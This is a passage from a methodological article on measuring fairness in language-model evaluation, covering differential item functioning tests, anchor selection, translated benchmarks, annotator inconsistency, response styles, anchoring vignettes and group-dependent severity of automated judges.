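The reference group has 120 passes, compared with an expected 101.3, and χ² is about 11.4, above the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American exam organization, converts the odds ratio to a "delta" scale by calculating −2.35 ln α. The result here is −1.63, where the minus sign means that the criterion favours the reference group. DIF counts as large if the delta value is at least 1.5 in absolute size and also significantly greater than 1, as *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) explains. The standard error in the example is about 0.47, so −1.63 is significantly different from zero but not significantly beyond −1, and the DIF counts as intermediate. With the same pattern of results from about 1,300 users, it would count as large. If the 825 results had instead come from 165 users with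 five correlated conversations each, the standard error would be about 0.82 and the DIF would be barely significant.

Pass rates are more intuitive than delta values, which are hard to relate to what users experience. If members of the focal group passed as often as reference users in the same stratum, 73.6% of them would pass. The harder criterion therefore lowers the focal group's pass rate by almost 14 percentage points.

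The same calculation works for judges that score from 0 to 2 or from 1 to 5. The analyst uses average scores instead of pass rates and divides the difference by the standard deviation. On this measure, Maeda and Lu call a significant difference intermediate if it is at least 0.17 and large if it is at least 0.25.

### Logistic regression and item response theory

The common odds ratio can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose the low stratum stays as it is, but in the high stratum 60 of 100 reference users and 75 of 100 focal users pass. The odds ratio is 2 in the low stratum and 0.5 in the high one, and the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

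Logistic regression avoids this by letting the group difference vary with the score S on the other criteria:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

An item shows uniform DIF if β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, and non-uniform DIF if β₃ differs from zero. If S is 0 for the low stratum and 1 for the high one, the table above gives β₂ = −0.69 and β₃ = 0, so bluntness is 0.69 logits harder for the focal group in both strata. In the modified version, β₂ is still −0.69 but β₃ is 1.39, so the focal group's disadvantage in the low stratum becomes an advantage of the same size in the high stratum.

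Both methods match responses on an observed score, so they have the same problem that Sočan described for individual users. At the same score, members of the group with the higher average probably have higher true adherence. The focal group has the higher average in the constructed example, so the table understates the DIF if the other criteria are sound. The error is larger when there are few criteria. The benchmark by Ma and colleagues has five per user, which leaves only four for matching.

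Tests based on item response theory use the formula with δ and γ and estimate θ, as an unobserved variable, together with the parameters of the criteria. In a likelihood-ratio test, the analyst fits the model with δ and γ fixed at zero for the criterion being tested, then again with both free. If DIF is absent, twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. In a Wald test, the analyst fits only the model with both free and compares the estimates of δ and γ with their standard errors.

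These tests handle measurement error better, but they need more data. *Checking Equity* cites a recommendation of 500 people per group for a version that also allows for guessing, and recommends the Mantel–Haenszel test for small samples. The tests that need more data also depend more on the formula being right. Wallin and Huang describe research in which using an unsuitable curve for the pass rate led to false findings of DIF.

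### What a flagged criterion means

A criterion with DIF isn't necessarily unfair. *Checking Equity* describes a question about childhood illnesses in a Czech medical school's entrance exam, which women answered better than men with similar scores. Content experts attributed this to women spending more time with children, but kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of about 42,000 school exam questions, and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to topics the exam was supposed to cover.

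Adherence criteria raise the same issue. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the model really is worse at being blunt with the focal group than at following that group's other preferences. The bluntness criterion then shows DIF even if the criterion and the judge both work perfectly. Someone has to read the responses to tell whether the DIF comes from the model's behavior or from a faulty judge.

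Small amounts of DIF can also matter. If the focal group's pass rate is three percentage points lower on each of ten criteria at equal true adherence, its expected total falls by 0.3 of a criterion, although a test might flag none of the ten. If half of the differences favour each group, they cancel out in the total, but users who care mainly about the harder criteria still get misleading scores.

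### The anchor problem

Each of these tests compares one criterion with others, called anchors, which the analyst assumes work the same way in all groups and uses to put the groups' scores on one scale. In the Mantel–Haenszel example, every criterion except bluntness is an anchor. If the anchors are too lenient with the focal group, they put focal users who don't belong in the high stratum there. Bluntness would then look too hard for the focal group even if it were the only criterion that worked the same way in both groups.

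The formula shows why the data can't settle this. Adding a constant c to the true adherence of everyone in the focal group and subtracting a × c from each criterion's δ leaves the predicted pass rates unchanged, so no set of scores can distinguish the two versions. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that, for uniform DIF and at least three criteria, this shift is the only thing left undetermined even with unlimited data. Recruiting more users makes the estimates more precise but doesn't help to choose c.

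Wallin and Huang illustrate the consequences with five items whose δ values are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If these were adherence criteria, the judge would treat both groups alike on the first three and be too lenient with the focal group on the last two. An analyst who chooses the fifth as the anchor gets −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The judge then seems too strict with the focal group on the three unbiased criteria, and the most biased criterion seems unbiased. The model also seems to serve the focal group 0.8 logits better than it does.

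DIF tests can miss the same bias as the factor models in the previous section. If a judge is stricter with the focal group by the same amount on every criterion, and all criteria have the same discrimination, focal users end up in lower strata, alongside reference users whom the model actually serves worse. The analyst then finds no DIF, whichever criteria serve as anchors, and reports the judge's strictness as impact.

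The scores do determine relative difficulty. They can show that bluntness, relative to brevity, is 0.8 logits harder for the focal group than for the reference group. They can't show whether the difference comes from bluntness, brevity or both. Some analysts report only such pairwise comparisons, which avoids the problem but leaves them unable to say which group the model serves better.

Analysts often select anchors from the data. In a common procedure called purification, they test each criterion against all the others, remove the flagged ones from the matching score, and repeat until the set of flagged criteria stops changing. This works if the remaining criteria are sound. But the starting set influences which criteria get flagged, so a stable result doesn't prove that the anchors are good. A single anchor gives an imprecise scale, but each additional one increases the risk of including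 a faulty criterion.

Choosing anchors on independent grounds seems better. For example, a script can check whether a reply stays under 60 words, so a judge's attitude toward either group can't affect that criterion if both groups write in the same language. But length can still be a misleading anchor. If the model tends to pad its replies to the focal group but follows those users' other preferences normally, the script will record real failures, and an analyst who treats length as representative will wrongly conclude that the model serves the focal group worse overall. A good anchor must be scored correctly and must also reflect how well the model follows the group's preferences in general.

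### DIF in translated benchmarks

The largest recent application to language models concerns translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on seven language versions of Global MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The groups are the language versions of each test, and the same models answer every version. For each language, they estimated the difficulty of every question in logits, used anchor questions to put the scale on the English one, and then tested whether each remaining question had become harder or easier relative to the anchors.

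On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions showed significant DIF relative to English. Across languages, the share ranged from 34% to 63% on MGSM, with the highest shares in Swahili and Telugu, and from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili on MMLU. The average shift in difficulty, including questions without significant DIF, was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. Both averages are above the ETS threshold for large DIF, about 0.64 logits, but random error in the difficulty estimates makes them look larger than they are.

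For comparison, only about 6% of the exam questions that Maeda and Lu studied showed intermediate or greater DIF between boys and girls. Those questions were written under a process designed to avoid DIF and had not been translated.

The translation study's anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. This is a reasonable way to avoid assuming that models are equally capable in every language, but it also affects the results in several ways.

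The percentages exclude the anchors. On MGSM, 63 questions served as anchors and 187 were tested, so 48.3% is about 90 questions, or 36% of the benchmark if all the anchors are sound. Dhar and colleagues selected the anchors from the same answers they used for the test, so some questions qualified partly by luck, and ordinary significance tests don't account for this. The anchors also probably include many very easy or very hard questions, because a question that nearly every model solves in every language stays near the easy end of the ranking. Difficulty in logits is hardest to estimate for these very easy and very hard questions.

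The most important limitation is that stable ranks don't show whether all questions share a fault. If the instructions were confusing in Telugu, every question would become harder, the ranks would stay the same, and the whole effect would look like the models being worse at Telugu. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability is specific to individual questions and not an inherent property of a language. They have good evidence that questions shift relative to each other, but their test can't rule out an additional fault affecting a whole language, because the anchors remove any such effect before the test begins.

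Some of the apparent DIF may also come from the formula they used, which gives all questions the same discrimination. Suppose models are one logit less capable in Swahili than in English. A question with a discrimination of 1.5 then becomes 1.5 logits harder to answer, while one with a discrimination of 1 becomes one logit harder. Under their formula, the extra half logit appears as DIF even if the translation is perfect. This effect grows with the gap in ability, so it would produce more DIF in languages that models handle poorly, which is roughly the pattern in the results. A formula with separate discriminations fitted the answers better for every language and subject, but Dhar and colleagues say they couldn't use it for the DIF test because discrimination varied too much between languages to provide anchors.

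The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the finding that many translated questions change in relative difficulty. Repeating the test with other sets of anchors, as Wallin and Huang recommend when the right ones are uncertain, would show how much the percentages depend on the anchors. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might show different patterns. The study measured correct answers, not adherence to preferences, but a developer who translates a list of adherence criteria still has no reason to assume that the criteria will keep the same relative difficulty.

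### Anchor-free methods

Other methods don't require the analyst to name anchors. They rely on sparsity, the assumption that most criteria have no DIF. Among the solutions that fit the data equally well, they choose one that concentrates the DIF in a few criteria. The alignment method from the previous section relies on the same idea.

*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* describes a simple version. The analyst temporarily treats an arbitrary criterion as the anchor and estimates δ for all the others, then finds the shift c that minimizes the sum of |δ − a × c| and subtracts a × c from each δ. The initial choice of anchor doesn't affect the result. When all discriminations are 1, the best shift is the median of the δ values. For 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, the median is 0, so the method recovers the correct answer. Starting with the fifth criterion as the anchor gives −0.8,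 −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The median is then −0.8, and subtracting it gives the same answer.

This is guaranteed to work if more than half the criteria have no DIF and all discriminations are equal. If the largest discrimination is twice the smallest, the guarantee requires more than two thirds of the criteria to have no DIF. Fewer DIF-free criteria can be enough when the DIF is balanced, with some criteria too hard for the focal group and others too easy.

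Like alignment, the method fails when many criteria are biased in the same direction. If a judge is 0.8 logits too strict with the focal group on three criteria out of five, the median is −0.8, so the method flags the two sound criteria and underestimates how well the model serves that group by 0.8 logits. A large sample would narrow the confidence intervals but leave them centred on the wrong values.

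Another approach, the lasso, estimates all the parameters at once and adds a penalty for DIF that pushes small δ values to exactly zero. Criteria with a δ of zero then act as anchors. The penalty also shrinks the remaining estimates, so *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) notes that the method provides no valid p-values. The median-based method provides valid p-values by simulating how the shift would vary from sample to sample.

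One can also assume that the δ values average zero. In the five-item example the mean is 0.28, so this assumption would give the three sound criteria a DIF of −0.28 and reduce the other two to 0.32 and 0.52. Wallin and Huang stress that the responses alone justify neither this assumption nor sparsity. Both are beliefs about how faults arise, and the analyst has to defend them on other grounds.

The defence of sparsity is fairly convincing for international school tests. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for Measurement Bias*, use sparsity to rank 37 countries in the 2022 round of PISA, an assessment of 15-year-olds, without naming anchors or a reference country. They argue that experts design and review the questions carefully to limit DIF, so most questions should work alike in most countries. They criticize the standard method for depending on a threshold that PISA lowered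 from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022 without clearly explaining why.

Sparsity, the assumption that few items have DIF, is harder to defend for adherence scores. Few adherence criteria have gone through a comparable review, and one judge often scores all of them, so its biases are likely to affect many criteria in the same direction. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) acknowledges that when DIF is pervasive, the distinction between DIF and a real group difference weakens. Even the translated benchmarks are close to the limit of what sparsity allows. In Swahili, 69% of the tested MMLU questions showed DIF, which is about half of all the questions if no anchor had DIF.

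Sparsity is more plausible when the criteria have separate sources of error, for example if scripts check some, different judges score others, and users rate the rest. A fault in one scorer would then affect only some criteria.

### The missing test of adherence criteria

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) observed that research on fairness in machine learning had no counterpart to DIF. One now exists for benchmarks with correct answers, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a related method to language-model judges. But no published study appears to test adherence criteria for DIF between user groups.

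The closest work compares overall results. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalized conversations, reports differences of up to 37.8 percentage points between users with different habits of giving feedback, but comparing overall results can't show what causes such a large gap.

DIF tests, like invariance tests, are hard to apply to personalized benchmarks partly because users rarely share criteria. A DIF test needs enough shared criteria, such as "stays within the length the user asked for", to test one while matching responses on the rest. It also needs many users. For exams, Maeda and Lu put the requirement at hundreds or even thousands of people per group for each question. Gârbacea and colleagues' study of personal model rankings had 115 people, which would be too few by that standard even if they all belonged to one group.

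## Different preferences or different readings of the question

Researchers often treat users' own ratings as the truth when they check a judge or an adherence score. But a rating is an answer to a survey question, and two people can answer the same question differently even if a model serves them equally well. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarizes a standard account in which people work out what a question means, recall relevant information, form a judgment, and convert it into a point on the scale. Groups can differ at any of these steps.

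### One word, several questions

Annotators may disagree because they want different things or because they understood the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on people's ratings and choices, usually interpret disagreement as a difference in preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalization may be the right response to different preferences, but that the developer should improve the question if annotators understood it differently.

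Suppose Ana and Ben are each waiting for a medical test result and see two replies from an assistant. One explains the procedure and timetable, and the other offers reassurance. The table shows two possible explanations for why they might disagree about which is more helpful.

| Question | Ana | Ben, if he wants something different | Ben, if he reads "helpful" as "supportive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is more helpful? | Facts | Reassurance | Reassurance |
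| Which reply tells you more? | Facts | Facts | Facts |
| Which reply would you rather get? | Facts | Reassurance | Facts |

In both cases Ben calls the reassuring reply more helpful, and he would probably do so again next week. A consistency check, which tests whether someone gives the same answer twice, therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, but the last question can. If the developer asks only about helpfulness and Ben reads "helpful" differently, personalization will give him reassurance when he wants facts.

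Different preferences can be hard to separate from different readings of the question. Ben may read "helpful" as "supportive" because he usually wants support when he asks for help, in which case his reading is evidence about his preferences. Replacing "helpful" with "informative" would make his answers comparable with Ana's, but they would no longer show what he wants. A better question has to be clearer while still measuring what users want from help.

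### Answers without a settled preference

Some answers don't reflect a stable preference, however people read the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many respondents had no real opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

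Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, each with its own remedy:

| Type of response | What it reflects | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Considerations that happened to stand out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the measurement, such as a misunderstood task | Fix the question or screen the annotators |
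| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly still forming | Train on it, and represent disagreement |

They looked for these types in two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 68,371 scored responses from conversations between language models and 1,500 people. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and couldn't see the underlying score of 1 to 100.

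Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56.4% of the similar pairs they rated. This probably overstates how unstable the ratings are, because the search matched prompts and not responses. Participants rated up to four models' responses to the same prompt, and could reasonably score a good reply and a poor one differently. Of the 136 conflicting pairs in the main analysis, only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 of those came from the same model.

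The 44 repeats are a much better test. The two scores differed by 35 points on average, and one participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that was still forming. In one case, the same person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers counted this as a constructed preference because one could see the answer as either balanced or evasive.

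This classification is partly circular. The researchers called a conflict a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about the exchange, so it isn't surprising that all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar content fell into that category. Participants may also have scored a greeting relative to the other replies on the screen. Because the 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

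In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and compared the ratings the same person gave to both prompts in a pair. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of 673 comparisons. But 392 of the 673 comparisons came from pairs in which the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful.

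The three pairs they judged equivalent are more informative. In 16.7% of comparisons within those pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Those two ratings seem hard to defend as a stable judgment. Still, the second wording's average rating was also 15 points lower, so many annotators may have seen a real difference between the requests.

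### What removing inconsistent raters does

According to the abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, removing inconsistent PluriHarms annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. These are the paper's best-known figures, but its detailed results suggest smaller effects.

The 13.2-point difference is between annotators below and above the median inconsistency. If the two halves are about the same size, dropping the less consistent half moves the overall mean by about 6.6 points. To produce the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority, with 50 as the dividing line. Using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11, and the published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. Some flips would probably occur with any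 half of the annotators, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. Removing a random half would show how many, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

It is also doubtful that the measure captures inconsistency. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy, they calculate

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings

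Suppose five prompts about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. One annotator rates them 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 75 and 95. If their ratings are equally spread overall, the second annotator has the higher ratio and counts as less consistent, although she may be distinguishing between more and less harmful prompts. Li and colleagues built the dataset to include such gradations. A high ratio may therefore mean that an annotator judges case by case, and a low ratio may mean that they object to the whole theme. This could also explain why annotators with low ratios rated prompts as more harmful overall (a correlation of −0.65).

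None of these analyses tested measurement invariance, which here means that different groups interpret the questions the same way. One annotator might always take "harmful" to mean illegal, while another always takes it to mean upsetting. Both could pass every consistency check, and their answers would count as genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues provide good evidence that some ratings are unstable, but they acknowledge this limitation and recommend differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, comparisons of factor structure across groups, and interviews.

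### Who a consistency filter removes

Removing inconsistent raters could exclude a group's views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained little of the variation in inconsistency, which is some evidence that their filter doesn't disproportionately remove any demographic group. But their statistical model included only 97 annotators, and they say it can't rule out small effects.

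The group at risk also does not have to be a demographic one. The annotators whom their filter would remove rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average. If these people are more permissive, or judge more case by case, removing them would also remove their values from the data. The remaining annotators would agree with each other more, and the developer could mistake that for better data.

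Other filters may have a clearer demographic effect. A common one discards people who agree with both a statement and its opposite. According to *Clusters of cultures*, agreeing with statements regardless of their content is more common among older people and people with less education, so this filter would tend to remove more of them. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports the same pattern for these groups in the United States, and also for people with low socioeconomic status.

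It seems better to discard unreliable answers than to exclude everyone who gave them. It also seems worth checking how many answers each group loses and how its average changes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of the items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate individual consistency. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people with no preference don't have to make one up.

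### Response styles

People who understand a question the same way and have firm opinions may still use the scale differently. Response styles are habits of using a scale that don't depend on the content of the question. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree, and extreme responding is a tendency to choose the ends of the scale. Leniency, a tendency to give high marks, is easy to confuse with acquiescence. A lenient user gives a reply a good score and disagrees that it "ignored my preferences", whereas an acquiescent user may agree with both praise and complaints. *UXBench Pro* distinguishes lenient from critical users.

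Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, illustrate the problem with three fictional countries and a nine-point scale. People in country B feel more strongly than people in country A, but they use the middle options for a wider range of feelings, so the typical answer in both countries is 6 and the ratings hide the difference. People in country C feel the same as people in B but prefer the outer options, so their typical answer is 8, which wrongly suggests that they feel more strongly.

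They then reanalysed a study of love in 45 countries, which had reported that intense love experiences become more common with economic development up to a point, then less common. Once their model allowed for extreme responding, the estimated curvature shrank from −0.06 to −0.04, and its credible interval included zero. This weakens the original finding but doesn't refute it. Ulitzsch and colleagues say no adjustment is clearly best and recommend trying several.

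Ratings of AI output show similar differences. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) asked 361 people in Japan, Argentina and Italy to rate music clips on 12 qualities, such as sweet, sour and happy, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.69 in Japan and just under 2 in the other two countries. Japanese participants chose 1 or 5 for 26% of their ratings, compared with 48% in Argentina and 47% in Italy.

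To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each participant's average from their ratings and divided by the spread. The overall difference between countries disappeared, and they concluded that most of it came from how people used the scale. That doesn't follow, because subtracting each person's average removes any overall difference between countries, whatever its cause. The difference would also have disappeared if Japanese listeners really had perceived more of every quality. Applied to adherence ratings, this correction would hide a real failure along with the effects of response style.

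The differences that remained after the correction are more informative. Participants in Italy and Japan mostly labelled rough, dissonant clips sour, while participants in Argentina mostly labelled them bitter. A general habit of giving high or extreme ratings can't easily explain this difference. It could still come from perception or from how people use the words for "sour" and "bitter", which is the same ambiguity as with "helpful".

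Nationality doesn't reliably predict response style. *Clusters of cultures* cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* says American respondents tend to choose the ends of a scale. *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* describes a study in which people from more collectivist environments gave more extreme answers. In the music study, however, the Japanese participants gave fewer extreme answers than the other two groups, so a developer can't just apply a standard correction for each country.

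Simulated users don't solve the problem either, because they can introduce another response style. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), 27% of human answers were at the ends of the scale, compared with 2.4% of answers from the language model GPT-5.4 mini.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes measure how each person uses a rating scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method. Respondents rate their own situation, then use the same scale to rate the situations of several fictional people described in short texts. Because everyone reads the same texts, differences in these ratings show differences in how respondents use the scale.

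For adherence, the vignettes could be two sample conversations with a fictional user who has asked for short answers. In the weak one, the assistant replies with three paragraphs, and in the strong one, it replies with a single clear sentence. Ana and Ben rate both conversations from 0 to 100 and then rate how well their own assistant followed their preferences.

| | Weak conversation | Strong conversation | Own assistant | Corrected rating |
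|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 90 | 70 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 20 | 50 | 44 | 0.8 |

The correction sets the weak conversation to 0 and the strong one to 1 for everybody:

corrected rating = (own rating − weak) / (strong − weak)

Ana's rating becomes (70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.6, and Ben's becomes (44 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.8. Ben gave his assistant a much lower score than Ana gave hers, but his assistant did better relative to the same two conversations. For scales with only a few options, King and colleagues use a simpler version that records where a person's own rating falls among their ratings of the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions: below all three, equal to one of them, between two neighboring ones, or above all three. Someone who gives two vignettes the same rating may fit several positions, and in the formula above a tie would mean dividing by zero.

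King and colleagues tested the method by asking 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns. The Chinese respondents reported more say. After the correction the order reversed, and 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below a fictional man who can't vote and "suffers in silence". The study had no objective measure to confirm the corrected order, but it is far more plausible given the two countries' political systems.

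The method assumes response consistency, meaning that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the characters. Suppose Ben is stricter with his own assistant and would have given the same service 54 if a stranger had received it. His corrected rating should then be about 1.1 instead of 0.8. *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) describes such a failure in health surveys. Older respondents often ignored instructions to imagine the characters as their own age and judged them by the standards for younger people. After the correction, health seemed not to decline with age.

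It also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone sees the same level of quality in a vignette. Grol-Prokopczyk gives the example of an obese character who seems healthy to people in a poor country, where obesity suggests having enough to eat, and unhealthy to people in a rich one. Similarly, one group might see a one-sentence reply as exactly what the user asked for, while another might see it as dismissive. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions in eight African and Asian countries and found violations of both between countries.

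Vignettes therefore correct for differences in how people use a scale, but only if everyone reads the question the same way. Rankings of the vignettes can sometimes suggest that people don't. If one sample reply is informative but cold and another is kind but vague, a group that reads "helpful" as "supportive" may rank them in the opposite order from everyone else. A different ranking is a reason not to apply the correction, but it doesn't show whether the group reads the question differently or has different preferences.

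Vignettes also take time to read, which is partly why *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tried replacing the texts with pictures.

### Interviews, paired choices and several questions

The most direct way to find out how people read a question is to ask them. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone what they thought a question meant and how they reached their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators. To compare groups, a developer would need several people from each, and ideally interviewers who speak the language they answered in. The method assumes that people can describe their reasoning accurately, which is less certain for quick judgments. A few interviews can show that some people read a question a certain way, but not how common that reading is, so the next step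 is to turn the different readings into separate questions and ask a larger sample.

Paired choices avoid most differences in scale use, because a habit of rating everything higher doesn't affect which of two replies someone prefers. In the music study, Spanio and colleagues also asked participants to compare clips from an original model and a fine-tuned one on a slider from 0 to 10, where 5 meant no preference. The median was 5.6 in Argentina, 5.2 in Italy and 5.0 in Japan. A habit of giving high ratings can't explain this difference, although participants in some countries may still choose the ends of the slider more often than those in others.

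Comparing users by their paired choices still requires everyone to judge the replies on the same quality, and Ben's different reading of "helpful" would affect his choices as much as his ratings. A user who has no preference between two greetings will also pick one if required to, so it helps to allow ties. Choices alone, like the Bradley–Terry scores calculated from them, can't show which of two users the model serves better.

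Choices may also reflect the rater's circumstances. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could change which replies annotators prefer. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their choices could shift in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't remove the bias. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no results yet.

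Asking several questions about each quality, some worded in the opposite direction, can correct for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Suppose two users rate "The reply followed my preferences" and "The reply ignored my preferences" from 1 to 5. The first answers 4 and 2. The second has the same opinion but tends to agree, and answers 5 and 3. Reversing the second rating (subtracting it from 6) and then averaging gives both users a score of 4. Averaging without reversing gives 3 for the first user and 4 for the second, which measures how readily each agrees. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses an index of this kind to compare language models with human respondents.

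This works if acquiescence shifts both answers by the same amount and the two statements are opposites. It doesn't correct for leniency, because a lenient user agrees more with the praise and less with the complaint, both of which raise the score.

Asking several narrower questions can also separate different readings of "helpful". A developer can ask how informative a reply was, how supportive it was, whether it gave the user something to do, and whether the user would want another like it, rather than only how helpful it was. With enough users, the developer can then test each question for DIF, which is impossible with a single overall rating. But the narrower questions still have to mean the same thing to everyone, and a longer questionnaire may lead to more careless answers.

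## Automated judges that are stricter with some groups

Asking users several careful questions about every response is slow and expensive, so most adherence scores come from automated judges. These judges differ in severity, just as human examiners do. On the logit scale, a judge's severity distorts a comparison between groups only if the judge is stricter with one group than another.

### The many-facet Rasch model

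Exam boards that employ several examiners have to separate an examiner's strictness from the quality of the work. The many-facet Rasch model does this by adding up four influences on the logit scale. If judge j scores response n on criterion i, then

log [ P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ] = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the response (its true adherence), δ is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the judge's severity, and τ is the threshold for moving up to the next score. A pass/fail criterion has only one threshold, so the left-hand side is the log-odds of passing.

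Differential rater functioning means that a judge is stricter or more lenient with one group than its overall severity predicts. To test for it, psychometricians add a term for each combination of judge j and group g:

log [ P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ] = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ − βⱼg

If β is 0.5 for the focal group, a 70% chance of passing (0.85 logits) drops to about 59% (0.35 logits). The same penalty is easy to overlook on criteria that nearly every response passes, because it only lowers a 95% chance to 92%.

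If the only scores come from judges, estimating β has the same problem as choosing anchors for a DIF test, because a penalty that every judge applies to a group looks the same as worse responses for that group. Analysts often assume that the judges' β values for each group average zero. This lets them find a judge that is stricter with the focal group than the other judges, but not a bias that all the judges share. Finding a shared bias requires scores from outside the panel, usually from people.

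### Nine models rating hate speech

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol use human scores in this way. Their data come from a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten items, ranging from how respectful a comment is to whether it calls for genocide. They fitted the model to the human ratings to get a hatefulness score for each comment and a difficulty for each item. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, then answered the same questions. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the comment scores and item difficulties fixed at the values from the human ratings and estimated only what depended on the language models.

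In this study, a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater flags hate less readily. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

For the group comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments for which at least three quarters of the human raters agreed on a single target group. Nine models and 14 target groups gave 126 values of β, of which 82 were significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the 5% level, or 13 at the 10% level. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable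 models tended to flag less readily and the less capable ones more readily.

The 82 significant terms are good evidence that the models' severity depends on the target group. Not all of these differences are large, because with thousands of ratings even a small one is significant. The result for Muslims may mean that the models are oversensitive to comments targeting Muslims, or that the people who set the scale underrated those comments. The second explanation is realistic because earlier research on the same collection found that people rate comments differently when the comments target their own group. Comparing the models with human scores reveals a bias that all the models share, but only as a disagreement with those particular people.

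Severity also depends on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag hate. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84. This drop of 0.61 logits is larger than the penalty in the example above, even though the comments stayed the same. A severity estimate therefore applies to a judge and its prompt together.

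### From targets of comments to users

The groups in this study are the people the comments are about, not the people a model serves. A judge that is quick to flag comments about Muslims may or may not be stricter when it scores responses written for Muslim users. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend the method for judges of model output but don't demonstrate it on them.

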